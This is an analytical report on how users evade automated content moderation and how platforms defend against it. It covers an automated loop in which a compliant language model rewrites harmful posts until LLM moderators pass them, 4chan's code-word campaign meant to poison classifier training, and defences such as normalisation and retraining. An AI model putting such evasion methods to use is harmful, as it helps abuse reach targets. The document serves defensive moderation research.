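Niverthi and colleagues could usually match a banned user's new account to the old one by comparing usernames, edited pages and writing style. On average, the correct match was near the top of the software's ranked list (a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97, where 1 means always first). That probably overstates what other sites could do, because the data include only people Wikipedia had already caught, and an anonymous board has no usernames or editing history to compare. Even on Reddit, moderators identified only 10% of people evading bans, according to company figures that Niverthi and colleagues cite.

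### Twelve rounds of rewriting

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) is the best measurement of adaptive evasion against current moderation systems. It draws on 5,002 posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Users had disguised these posts well enough to get past the platforms' own moderation, and other users later reported them. The posts cover abuse, pornography, gambling and fraud, spam, and advertising that lures people to contacts outside the platform. Five professional moderators recorded what each post really meant and how it was disguised.

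Jian and colleagues sorted the posts into 229 groups by content and disguise and had a language model write one rewriting instruction for each group. They then repeated the following steps for twelve rounds.

1. A language model rewrites every post in the group according to the instruction.
2. The LLM moderator under test decides whether to block each rewrite and gives a short reason.
3. Another model call scores how well the harmful meaning has survived, from 0 to 1.
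4. A further call reads the decisions, reasons and scores and proposes a better instruction, which replaces the old one only if the group's overall score rises.

A rewrite counts as a success if the moderator lets it through and its meaning scores at least 0.5. The table gives the results for seven leading models, in percent.

| LLM moderator | Posts missed as their authors wrote them | Successful rewrites, all posts | Successful rewrites, abuse |
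|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7 | 73.1 | 46.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2 | 73.2 | 57.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 73.0 | 48.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5 | 82.8 | 62.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6 | 85.4 | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3 | 86.2 | 71.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3 | 88.8 | 78.6 |
| Average | 38.4 | 80.3 | 62.5 |

The average success rate was 80.3%, and most of the increase came in the early rounds. Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, at 62.5%, and pornography the easiest, at 91.7%. Jian and colleagues suggest that categories are most vulnerable when people can express them in flexible or coded ways.

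These percentages include posts that the moderator had already missed, so they aren't attack success rates in the usual sense. Rewriting added about 42 points to the 38.4% that got through unchanged, which means at least 68% of the posts the moderator had caught passed after rewriting. That is still very high for models of this quality.

The automatic check on meaning made errors in both directions. People reviewed 438 rewrites that had passed a moderator and found that 44 of the 272 the check had accepted were no longer harmful. Correcting for that alone would lower the average from 80.3% to about 67%. However, the check had rejected the other 166 rewrites, and people still recognised the harm in 128 of them. Jian and colleagues therefore treat their figure as a lower bound. It probably is too low, but the reviewed sample isn't enough to tell exactly by how much, because half of it was drawn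 from each side of the cut-off.

### How much depends on the attacker's tools

Jian and colleagues used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, for rewriting, scoring and revising the instructions, because it refuses fewer such requests than the leading models do. The success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro was 73.0% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 refused, added warnings or wrote something harmless in 79% of cases.

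Gemini 3.1 Pro had missed 37.1% of the original posts. Twelve rounds of rewriting with Qwen3-32B did hardly better than posting the originals, and rewriting with GPT-5.5 made the posts much easier to block. Changing the rewriting model also changed the judge of whether the meaning had survived, so not all of the difference comes from the quality of the rewriting. The 80.3% figure is for a capable and compliant rewriting model, and an ordinary user working by hand might do better or worse. A determined user will choose the most compliant model available, so refusals by other models offer little protection.

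An attacker also does better with feedback from the moderator they are trying to evade. Jian and colleagues took 1,000 final rewrites aimed at each of three moderators and submitted them to the other two. Between 49% and 55% evaded detection, 14 to 21 points more than the original posts had. Rewriting with direct feedback had gained 36 to 41 points. Switching to another company's model would therefore reduce the threat to a platform, at least until its users learn to evade the new model.

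### Does more training help?

Jian and colleagues tested whether training on a platform's own data would help by fine-tuning three small models on 5,000 expert-labelled posts, half of them harmful. They then reran the twelve rounds from the start.

| Small model | Success rate before fine-tuning | Success rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
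| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

Only Qwen3-4B improved, mostly on pornography, where the attack success rate fell from 98.6% to 79.0%. On abuse, the rate changed by no more than four points for any of the three models.

The training posts were ordinary examples from a platform, not posts chosen or altered because they fooled the model, so this wasn't adversarial training in the strict sense. A closer test would train each model on the rewrites that fooled it and then run the search again, as Bespalov and colleagues did with ToxicTrap. Still, the result suggests that collecting more labelled posts is a poor substitute for adversarial training.

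*EvoHarmBench* also contains no harmless posts, so it can't measure false positives, and a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score. The advertising moderator is instructed to let a post through when the evidence is insufficient. A stricter instruction would presumably stop more rewrites but also block more harmless posts. Chinese has unusually many ways to disguise a word, so the rates may be lower in other languages. The figures also may not hold for the newer models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released.

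Other recent evasion studies found similar results. Yang and colleagues often needed only one to three tries to get harmful text past thirteen moderation systems. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) got some pornographic images past three commercial services with simple alterations.

### When the text holds no signal

All the rewrites in *EvoHarmBench* had to keep a meaning that another language model could recognise. Users who agree on a private code don't have to meet this requirement, because only they need to understand the post.

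The best-documented attempt began on 4chan. In September 2016, Google announced a machine-learning system against online abuse, and on 22 September a thread on 4chan's politics board called for "Operation Google", in which participants would replace slurs with the names of technology companies and products, including Google. According to Quartz's *Alt-right trolls are using these code words for racial slurs online*, they wanted to evade the algorithms and also make them block the companies' names.

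Users can also try to make retraining harm the platform by using a company's name as code in abusive posts. If moderators label these posts as harmful and add them to the training data, the classifier learns to treat the company's name as a sign of abuse. If moderators leave the posts out, the coded abuse gets through.

Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, tested whether software could tell hateful uses of the code words from ordinary ones. They labelled 1,999 tweets containing the words, of which 1,048 used them to attack a group, and trained a simple classifier on the words in each tweet. It was right 79.4% of the time. Many of the hateful tweets could be identified from the surrounding text, because people who used the code also tended to use words such as "destroy", political hashtags, or a typographic mark that antisemites put around names.

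That accuracy overstates how useful the classifier would be in practice. It caught 83% of the coded attacks but wrongly flagged 25% of the other tweets. About half of the tweets in the test were attacks, but nearly everybody who mentions Google means the company. If 10 of 1,000 posts containing "Google" were attacks, the classifier would catch about 8 and wrongly flag about 246 harmless posts.

For some posts the surrounding words don't help either. Suppose that on the forum where "teapot" means a fool, 100 people write "My neighbour is a real teapot collector". Thirty of them are mocking the neighbour's friends, and seventy mean crockery. A classifier that uses only the text must give all 100 posts the same score, so it either blocks them all, with a precision of 30%, or publishes them all, with a recall of zero. Adversarial training, like any other training, can only change which of the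 two happens.

### What context adds

A model can sometimes work out what a coded term means from other posts that use it. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Llama 3.3, a language model from 2024, could define terms that members of two extremist forums, the misogynistic Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront, use among themselves. For Incels, experts judged 44.7% of the definitions correct when the model was given only the term, and 90.3% when it was also given ten posts that used it.

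Recognising which words belong to the code was harder. The best of seven models reached an F1 of 80.0% on Incels and 64.4% on Stormfront. Incels users build many of their terms from a few recurring parts, which makes new terms easier to guess than those in a code made of ordinary words. Adding example posts helped most models find more of the terms but also caused more false alarms.

Context therefore helps with codes that people have already used many times in the same place. An anonymous board whose threads soon vanish may keep too few examples, and a new code has no earlier examples. Newer models know more codes and may infer them better, but a platform still has to choose how many false alarms to accept in order to catch more coded posts. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on coded language in Chinese online reviews and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest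 recall but lower precision, while a small Qwen model had the highest precision.

### Codes cost the writer readers

A private code also limits the author, because most outsiders won't understand it. Operation Google is a fairly clear example. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* reports that use of the word "google" on the politics board jumped to more than five times its normal rate on the first day. The burst ended by 26 September, although the word remained more common than before. Use of the slurs that "google" was meant to replace didn't noticeably change. On Twitter, the campaign's most popular hashtag appeared in 5 of about 3 million sampled tweets on its busiest day. Counting hashtags misses tweets that used the code without one, but the campaign evidently had much less effect outside 4chan than on it.

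Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tried to measure this trade-off in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They took 20 false statements about COVID-19 and disguised them in seven ways, replacing one to five important words in each statement. They asked language models to judge whether each statement was misinformation and, separately, to recover the original words. The table gives estimates for GPT-4o-mini, an older small model.

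| Disguise | Altered words at which half of the statements escape detection | Altered words at which a model recovers only half |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Rewording | 4.4 | 0.8 |

Code words needed the fewest substitutions to evade the detector, but the model standing in for the reader lost the meaning after even fewer. Two of the other disguises fooled the detector before the reader. Respelling a word so that it became a new one fooled the detector at 4.2 words and the reader at 4.6, a difference too small to mean much. The gap was larger for phonetic spelling. The detector was estimated to fail at 5.2 words, just beyond the five tested, while the reader model still recovered most of the words at every level.

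The readers in this experiment were language models with no shared history, so the results apply to codes that reach strangers. People who have spent months on the same board would understand far more. The test also required readers to recover the original words, which understates how well rewording works, because a faithful paraphrase can keep the meaning without letting anyone reconstruct the exact sentence. The trade-off probably matters for someone spreading a rumour to the general public, but someone taunting a target in front of friends can ignore it.

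### Is it enough to make evasion harder?

Defenders of adversarial training can reply that a platform doesn't need to stop everyone. Most people who post abuse presumably don't go through twelve rounds of rewriting. A better classifier is useful if it makes them give up, even though a determined user can still beat it.

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) used a classifier to examine 63 million Wikipedia comments and concluded that neither a few malicious users nor unregistered contributors accounted for most of the personal attacks. One person with several accounts would look like several users in such data, so persistent offenders' share of the attacks may be somewhat higher than it appears.

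Suppose 1,000 people want to post abuse on a forum, and retraining lowers each variant's chance of getting past the classifier from 20% to 6%.

| People | Tries each is willing to make | Succeed at 20% per try | Succeed at 6% per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 180 | 54 |
| 90 | 3 | 44 | 15 |
| 10 | 38 | 10 | 9 |
| All 1,000 | | 234 | 78 |

Retraining prevents two thirds of the abuse but barely affects the ten most determined people. The platform has solved most of its problem if those ten are only as rude as everyone else, but if they are stalking someone, it has failed the person who most needed protection.

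Most of the evidence on how much effort an attack takes comes from ToxicTrap. For the tweet classifier, adversarial training raised the average number of queries per attack from 48 to 75, or to 78 when the training mixed five kinds of attack. These averages probably understate the added effort, because they appear to include failed attacks, which were far more common after the training. Dividing the average by the success rate gives the number of queries per successful disguise, which rose from about 67 to about 670, or to about 1,280 with the mixed training. For the Jigsaw classifier, where the training worked less well, the same calculation gives a rise from about 50 to about 170.

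ToxicTrap also changed more of each tweet after the training, an average of 33% of the words compared with 19% before. Readers will find a post harder to understand when one word in three is different, so the author loses clarity as well as time. Bespalov and colleagues didn't ask people to read the altered tweets, so how much harder they are to understand is unknown.

A tenfold increase in effort would discourage nearly anyone who types each variant by hand, and a platform that counts blocked posts would easily notice 670 attempts. The increase would be a weaker deterrent to a user who has a language model write the variants. The user can also test them on a different moderator and post only the versions that pass, although the transfer results in *EvoHarmBench* suggest that about half of those would then fail on the platform. Each disguise also has to be found only once, because other users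 can copy it until the platform retrains.

These estimates all come from software or paid volunteers. None of the experiments followed real users after a block to see how many tried again, how often, and how many left. A platform could find out from its own logs by counting how many blocked posts are followed within an hour by a similar one from the same account or address. Without that count, nobody can say whether a forum's abusers behave more like the 900 or the ten.

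## What works alongside adversarial training?

Adversarial training makes any one disguise less likely to succeed, but it mostly covers the kinds of disguise in the training data and doesn't stop users from trying again. Other defences can fill these gaps. Some simplify the text so that many versions of a post look the same to the classifier. Others change the classifier itself or limit how often a user can test new versions.

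### Undoing the disguise

The simplest addition is to clean up the text before the classifier scores it. Gröndahl and colleagues removed every space from the training and test posts of their two character-based classifiers. "You are a fool" and "You are a fo ol" both become "youareafool", so adding or removing spaces can't change the score. On posts without spaces, this raised the F1 scores from 0.54 and 0.56 to 0.74 and 0.72. Adversarial training against missing spaces did slightly better, at 0.75 and 0.76, but it doesn't guarantee that other changes in spacing will leave the score unchanged. Removing spaces lowered F1 on unaltered posts by at most 0.03. It can also create accidental insults, since "half oolong" contains "fool" once the space is gone.

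Cleaning up text can also handle disguises that are missing from the training data. For the Polish classifier in *Baszta*, software changed look-alike letters and digits back to the originals, closed up spaced-out words and shortened repeated letters, without retraining the classifier. The table gives macro F1 on 520 disguised prompts, compared with 0.496 on the original prompts.

| Disguise | Present in the training data | Without clean-up | With clean-up |
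|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | Yes | 0.477 | 0.496 |
| Digits for letters | Yes | 0.415 | 0.471 |
| Missing accents | Yes | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| Extra spaces | No | 0.409 | 0.485 |
| Repeated letters | No | 0.296 | 0.476 |

The two largest gains were on the two disguises the classifier had not trained on. However, the same team wrote the disguises and the rules for undoing them, and it warns that the result doesn't cover an attacker who adapts. Nearly all the prompts were harmful, so the test also provides little evidence about whether clean-up makes the classifier flag more harmless posts.

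Spell-checking is riskier because the software has to guess which word the writer meant. Against typos, it came within 0.01 of adversarial training for three of Gröndahl and colleagues' seven classifiers and trailed by up to 0.18 for the other four. It needed no extra training data, and the test was hard because the researchers had designed the typos to survive a spell-checker.

A spell-checker can hide an insult by guessing the wrong word. If it replaces each unknown word with the most common word that differs by at most two letters, it will probably turn "f00l" into "full" or "feel", because both are more common than "fool". *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a similar repair step on language models solving reasoning tasks. The step restored the original word 67% of the time, but accuracy didn't improve significantly in any of eight tests and fell significantly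 in one. Platforms that use an LLM moderator may therefore gain little from spell-checking, although the test did not cover abusive messages.

Clean-up can also cancel out adversarial training if developers apply it to the training data, because it removes the disguises the classifier was supposed to learn from. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) reports this problem in a detector of machine-written text. The detector's final version trains on raw text, disguises included, and cleans up only the texts it classifies.

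### Classifiers that read characters

A classifier that reads characters instead of whole words needs less clean-up, because a misspelled word still shares most of its characters with the original. Google's Perspective adopted this approach for ten new languages in December 2021. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads the raw bytes of a post and learns which runs of one to four bytes belong together. It has no fixed vocabulary that a new spelling or emoji could fall outside.

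Lees and colleagues tested the model on English comments in which they had replaced up to half of the letters with look-alikes. It had not trained on such disguises, but it outperformed two models that split text into word pieces, whatever the share of letters replaced. All three got worse as that share rose. Further training on comments with 30% of the letters replaced restored the model's AUC to 0.86, its score on undisguised comments. One of the word-piece models received the same training and stayed about 0.02 below its own undisguised score. These results fit the suggestion by Kurita and colleagues that adversarial training works best on a model whose representation of text is already robust.

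Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, and will not directly help customers move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw cites advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that its users included the New York Times.

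Small platforms will lose a classifier that Google kept updating for them, probably including against published methods of disguising text. But Google retrained the model without version numbers or a list of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which a later version rescored a fixed collection of texts. About 10,000 texts went from being rated toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number rated toxic by 49%. A forum that removed posts above a fixed score would have become much more lenient without deciding to. A platform that runs its own classifier avoids these unannounced changes, but it has to do its own adversarial training.

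### Denoising and pairing models

Kurita and colleagues built a separate model to work out the original words. They altered 70% of the words in a large collection of web text and comments, hid another 10%, and trained the model to recover the originals from the spelling and the surrounding words. The surrounding words matter because some disguises are ordinary words, such as "duck" for a swear word. Training the model requires examples of the kinds of misspelling to expect but, unlike adversarial training, doesn't require knowing which insults people will disguise.

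Before adversarial training, the classifier built on this denoising model caught 64% of toxic Jigsaw comments with altered letters, compared with 61% for BERT. On toxic comments with added harmless phrases, BERT caught 88% and the denoising classifier 81%. Because the two models had different weaknesses, Kurita and colleagues averaged their scores. The table shows the results on comments with both kinds of disguise. The precision figures are calculated from the published recall and F1.

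| Classifier | Recall | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60% | 59% | 0.901 |
| Denoising model | 60% | 60% | 0.918 |
| Both | 73% | 50% | 0.921 |
| BERT, adversarial training | 77% | 51% | 0.940 |
| Denoising model, adversarial training | 73% | 51% | 0.932 |
| Both, adversarial training | 80% | 52% | 0.942 |

Without adversarial training, the pair's higher recall came largely from flagging more comments, toxic or not. With it, the pair caught about three more of every hundred toxic comments than BERT did, at about the same precision. This gain is real but small, and it requires running two models on every post. The gain was larger on the OffensEval tweets, where AUC rose from 0.769 for either model alone to 0.827, but that test set has only 860 tweets.

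Pairing classifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. *Baszta* averaged two versions of its classifier that differed in a single training setting. On four outside Polish datasets, the pair did no better than the single model on three and worse on the fourth.

Clean-up and denoising don't counter harmless text added to an insult. Gröndahl and colleagues argue that classifiers are vulnerable to this because they weigh a whole post, so enough friendly text outweighs the abuse, even though the insult is still an insult. Joining up the words of a post and adding a single friendly word cut the F1 of the character-based classifiers from 0.75 to between 0.52 and 0.55. Gröndahl and colleagues recommend methods that look for abuse anywhere in a post, such as keyword searches.

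A platform could also score each sentence separately and act on the highest score, but this would produce more false positives. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 10% of harmless ten-sentence posts.

### Switching off the parts that attacks exploit

Furniturewala and Zubiaga tried to protect classifiers without any training. They switched off each of a classifier's 144 attention heads one at a time, measured how much its errors on altered texts fell, and then permanently disabled the two heads whose removal helped most. The table compares the accuracy of this method, in percent, with that of the better of their two kinds of adversarial training.

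| Classifier and dataset | Ordinary texts, unmodified | Ordinary texts, two heads off | Altered texts, two heads off | Altered texts, best adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9 | 94.7 | 66.0 | 65.8 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5 | 93.9 | 73.1 | 69.0 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3 | 81.4 | 29.1 | 45.3 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2 | 85.5 | 29.8 | 58.9 |

On Jigsaw, switching off heads matched or beat adversarial training with almost no loss of accuracy. On ToxiGen, training on added examples worked much better than switching off heads. The results differ because the Jigsaw classifiers rely on a single head to recognise toxic comments. Attacks succeed mainly through that head, so disabling it stops most of them, whereas on ToxiGen they still succeed through the remaining heads.

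But a classifier that loses the head that recognises toxic comments should also catch fewer of them, and Furniturewala and Zubiaga's own results show that it does. They repeated the test on mixtures containing between 10% and 90% toxic texts. Accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of accuracy on toxic and on harmless texts, so the results for the 10% and 90% mixtures are enough to calculate each. The estimates below give the change, in percentage points, in the share of texts classified correctly after switching off two heads. They also fit the mixtures in between to within about a point.

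| Classifier and dataset | Toxic, as written | Harmless, as written | Toxic, altered | Harmless, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | −21 | +1 | 0 | +74 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | −41 | +3 | 0 | +97 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | −2 | +1 | +13 | +34 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | +1 | −3 | +40 | +26 |

On Jigsaw, the method caught almost no additional disguised abuse. Its whole gain came from the classifier no longer flagging altered harmless comments, and it made RoBERTa miss about 41 more of every 100 undisguised toxic comments. This loss didn't show in overall accuracy because only 7.9% of the test comments were toxic. On ToxiGen, where the method seemed to perform worse, it did catch some disguised hate that had previously been missed.

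Furniturewala and Zubiaga also created the altered texts by attacking the unmodified classifiers, so the results don't show how well the modified classifiers would resist attacks designed against them. A moderation team could try the method on its own classifier in an afternoon, but should measure recall on toxic posts separately. Customers of a commercial service can't use the method because it requires access to the model's internals.

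### Retraining on what gets through

All these defences become less useful as users adapt, so platforms have to keep collecting new examples. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, updates its moderation model every day with only a few hundred examples. According to *VLM as Policy* (2025), Kuaishou looks for videos where the model's decision conflicts with viewers' reactions, such as a video that the model passed but many viewers reported or disliked. Human reviewers decide each case, and the model trains on the ones it got wrong. It also trains on videos it correctly passed although some viewers disliked them, which should keep it from treating every complaint as a violation.

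An anonymous platform can copy most of this, but its user reports are less reliable. One of Kuaishou's sources is videos with more than 30 reports, and one person can file that many where new accounts are free. Human reviewers can keep false reports from producing wrong labels, but reviewing large numbers of them still wastes time.

*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that needs no retraining. It compares each post with a library of labelled cases and decides by a vote among all sufficiently similar ones. Moderators can therefore cover a new disguise by adding examples of it. They audit samples of recent decisions and add a batch to the library only if at least 95% of the sampled labels match their own judgment. This check would also make it harder for users to deliberately corrupt the data, as some 4chan users tried to do with company names.

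The best evidence on how often to retrain comes from a classifier that predicted engagement with questions on Stack Exchange. Its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 within a year, and retraining every 13 weeks kept it much steadier, according to *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026). Abuse may change more slowly than the topics people ask about, since much of the decline in hate speech detection that Di Bonaventura and colleagues measured over five years probably came from hateful posts becoming rarer.

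A platform can also retrain its classifier when monitoring detects a change. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tracks five signals, including the overall language of posts, the classifier's uncertainty and the number of harmful posts it misses, and retrains when any of them crosses a limit. Of the posts used for the update, 60% are harmful ones the classifier is likely to miss, 25% are harmless ones it is likely to flag, and 15% are ones it is unsure about.

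This raised recall from 84.5% to 87.8% on later comments from the same source, and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate, the entries that Vidgen and colleagues' annotators wrote to fool a classifier. Accuracy rose too, so the extra recall didn't simply come from flagging more posts. But Xin and colleagues counted missed posts using correct labels, which a live platform gets only after a delay, if at all.

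Some companies combine these updates with adversarial training. In the system described in *Yuvion LLM* (2026), one model searches for disguises that fool the current moderation model, which is then trained on the successful ones, evasion patterns from real traffic, and corrections by human staff. Its developers say that each round makes the model strictly harder to evade. That isn't guaranteed, since the German experiments showed that a classifier can get better at detecting one disguise and worse at detecting another.

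### Slowing down the user

Measures outside the classifier matter most against users who keep rewriting their posts. Jian and colleagues found that evasion rises substantially with repeated rewriting, so a platform can delay it by allowing fewer attempts or revealing less about each one. The table shows how well these measures work without lasting accounts, and their drawbacks.

| Measure | Without lasting accounts | Cost in privacy | Cost to harmless users |
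|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on user reports | Works if people check the reports | The platform keeps posts for training | Low if the update includes harmless posts |
| Human review | Works, but reviewers see no history | Staff read the posts | Posts wait for a decision |
| Limits on posts and retries | Weak, because a new account or address resets them | The platform stores addresses or device data | People who share an address can lose access together |
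| Less detailed refusals | Works in part | None | People can't tell what to correct |
| Phone verification | Replaces the missing identity | A number can reveal who somebody is | Shuts out people who won't or can't give one |

Retry limits can greatly slow down a user who can't get around them. If a forum blocks an address for the rest of the day after three rejected posts, the 38 tries from the earlier example take 13 days. Someone who can change addresses at will can make them all in an evening.

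The same limit can shut out harmless users. Suppose 100 students post once a day through a single school address, and the classifier wrongly rejects 4% of harmless posts. The school will reach three rejections on about three days in four, and everyone there will lose access even though nobody has written anything abusive. A forum could apply the limit only to rejected posts that resemble one another, since a user who is rewriting an insult submits many versions of the same thing. The forum would have to store rejected posts for a while.

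Less detailed refusals don't depend on identity, so they suit anonymous platforms better. Unlike Roblox's hash signs, they don't show users which words to change, so users learn less from each rejected post. Jian and colleagues' software received a short reason for each decision, which is more information than a user gets from seeing only that a post didn't appear. A platform can go further and show a rejected post only to its author, but this works poorly on boards that anyone can read without an account, because the author can easily check the thread as a visitor.

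When a refusal is vague, people whom the classifier has wrongly blocked, for example over a reclaimed word in an innocent post, can't correct the problem or contest the decision, and they may leave. No published field study seems to have measured how much vaguer refusals or retry limits reduce evasion, or how many harmless users they drive away.

Keeping posts for training reduces users' privacy. Perspective was trained partly on about 4.6 billion messages, some of them sent for scoring by customers who had not opted out. On a board whose threads soon disappear, users may reasonably expect their posts to be deleted too, and a training archive violates that expectation. Platforms could keep only the posts that fooled the classifier and delete the network addresses attached to them.

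Recognising banned users by their writing style worked well on Wikipedia, but on an anonymous platform it would intrude much further on privacy. To find a few offenders, the platform would have to profile everyone's writing, including that of people who came to talk about illness or abuse without being recognised.
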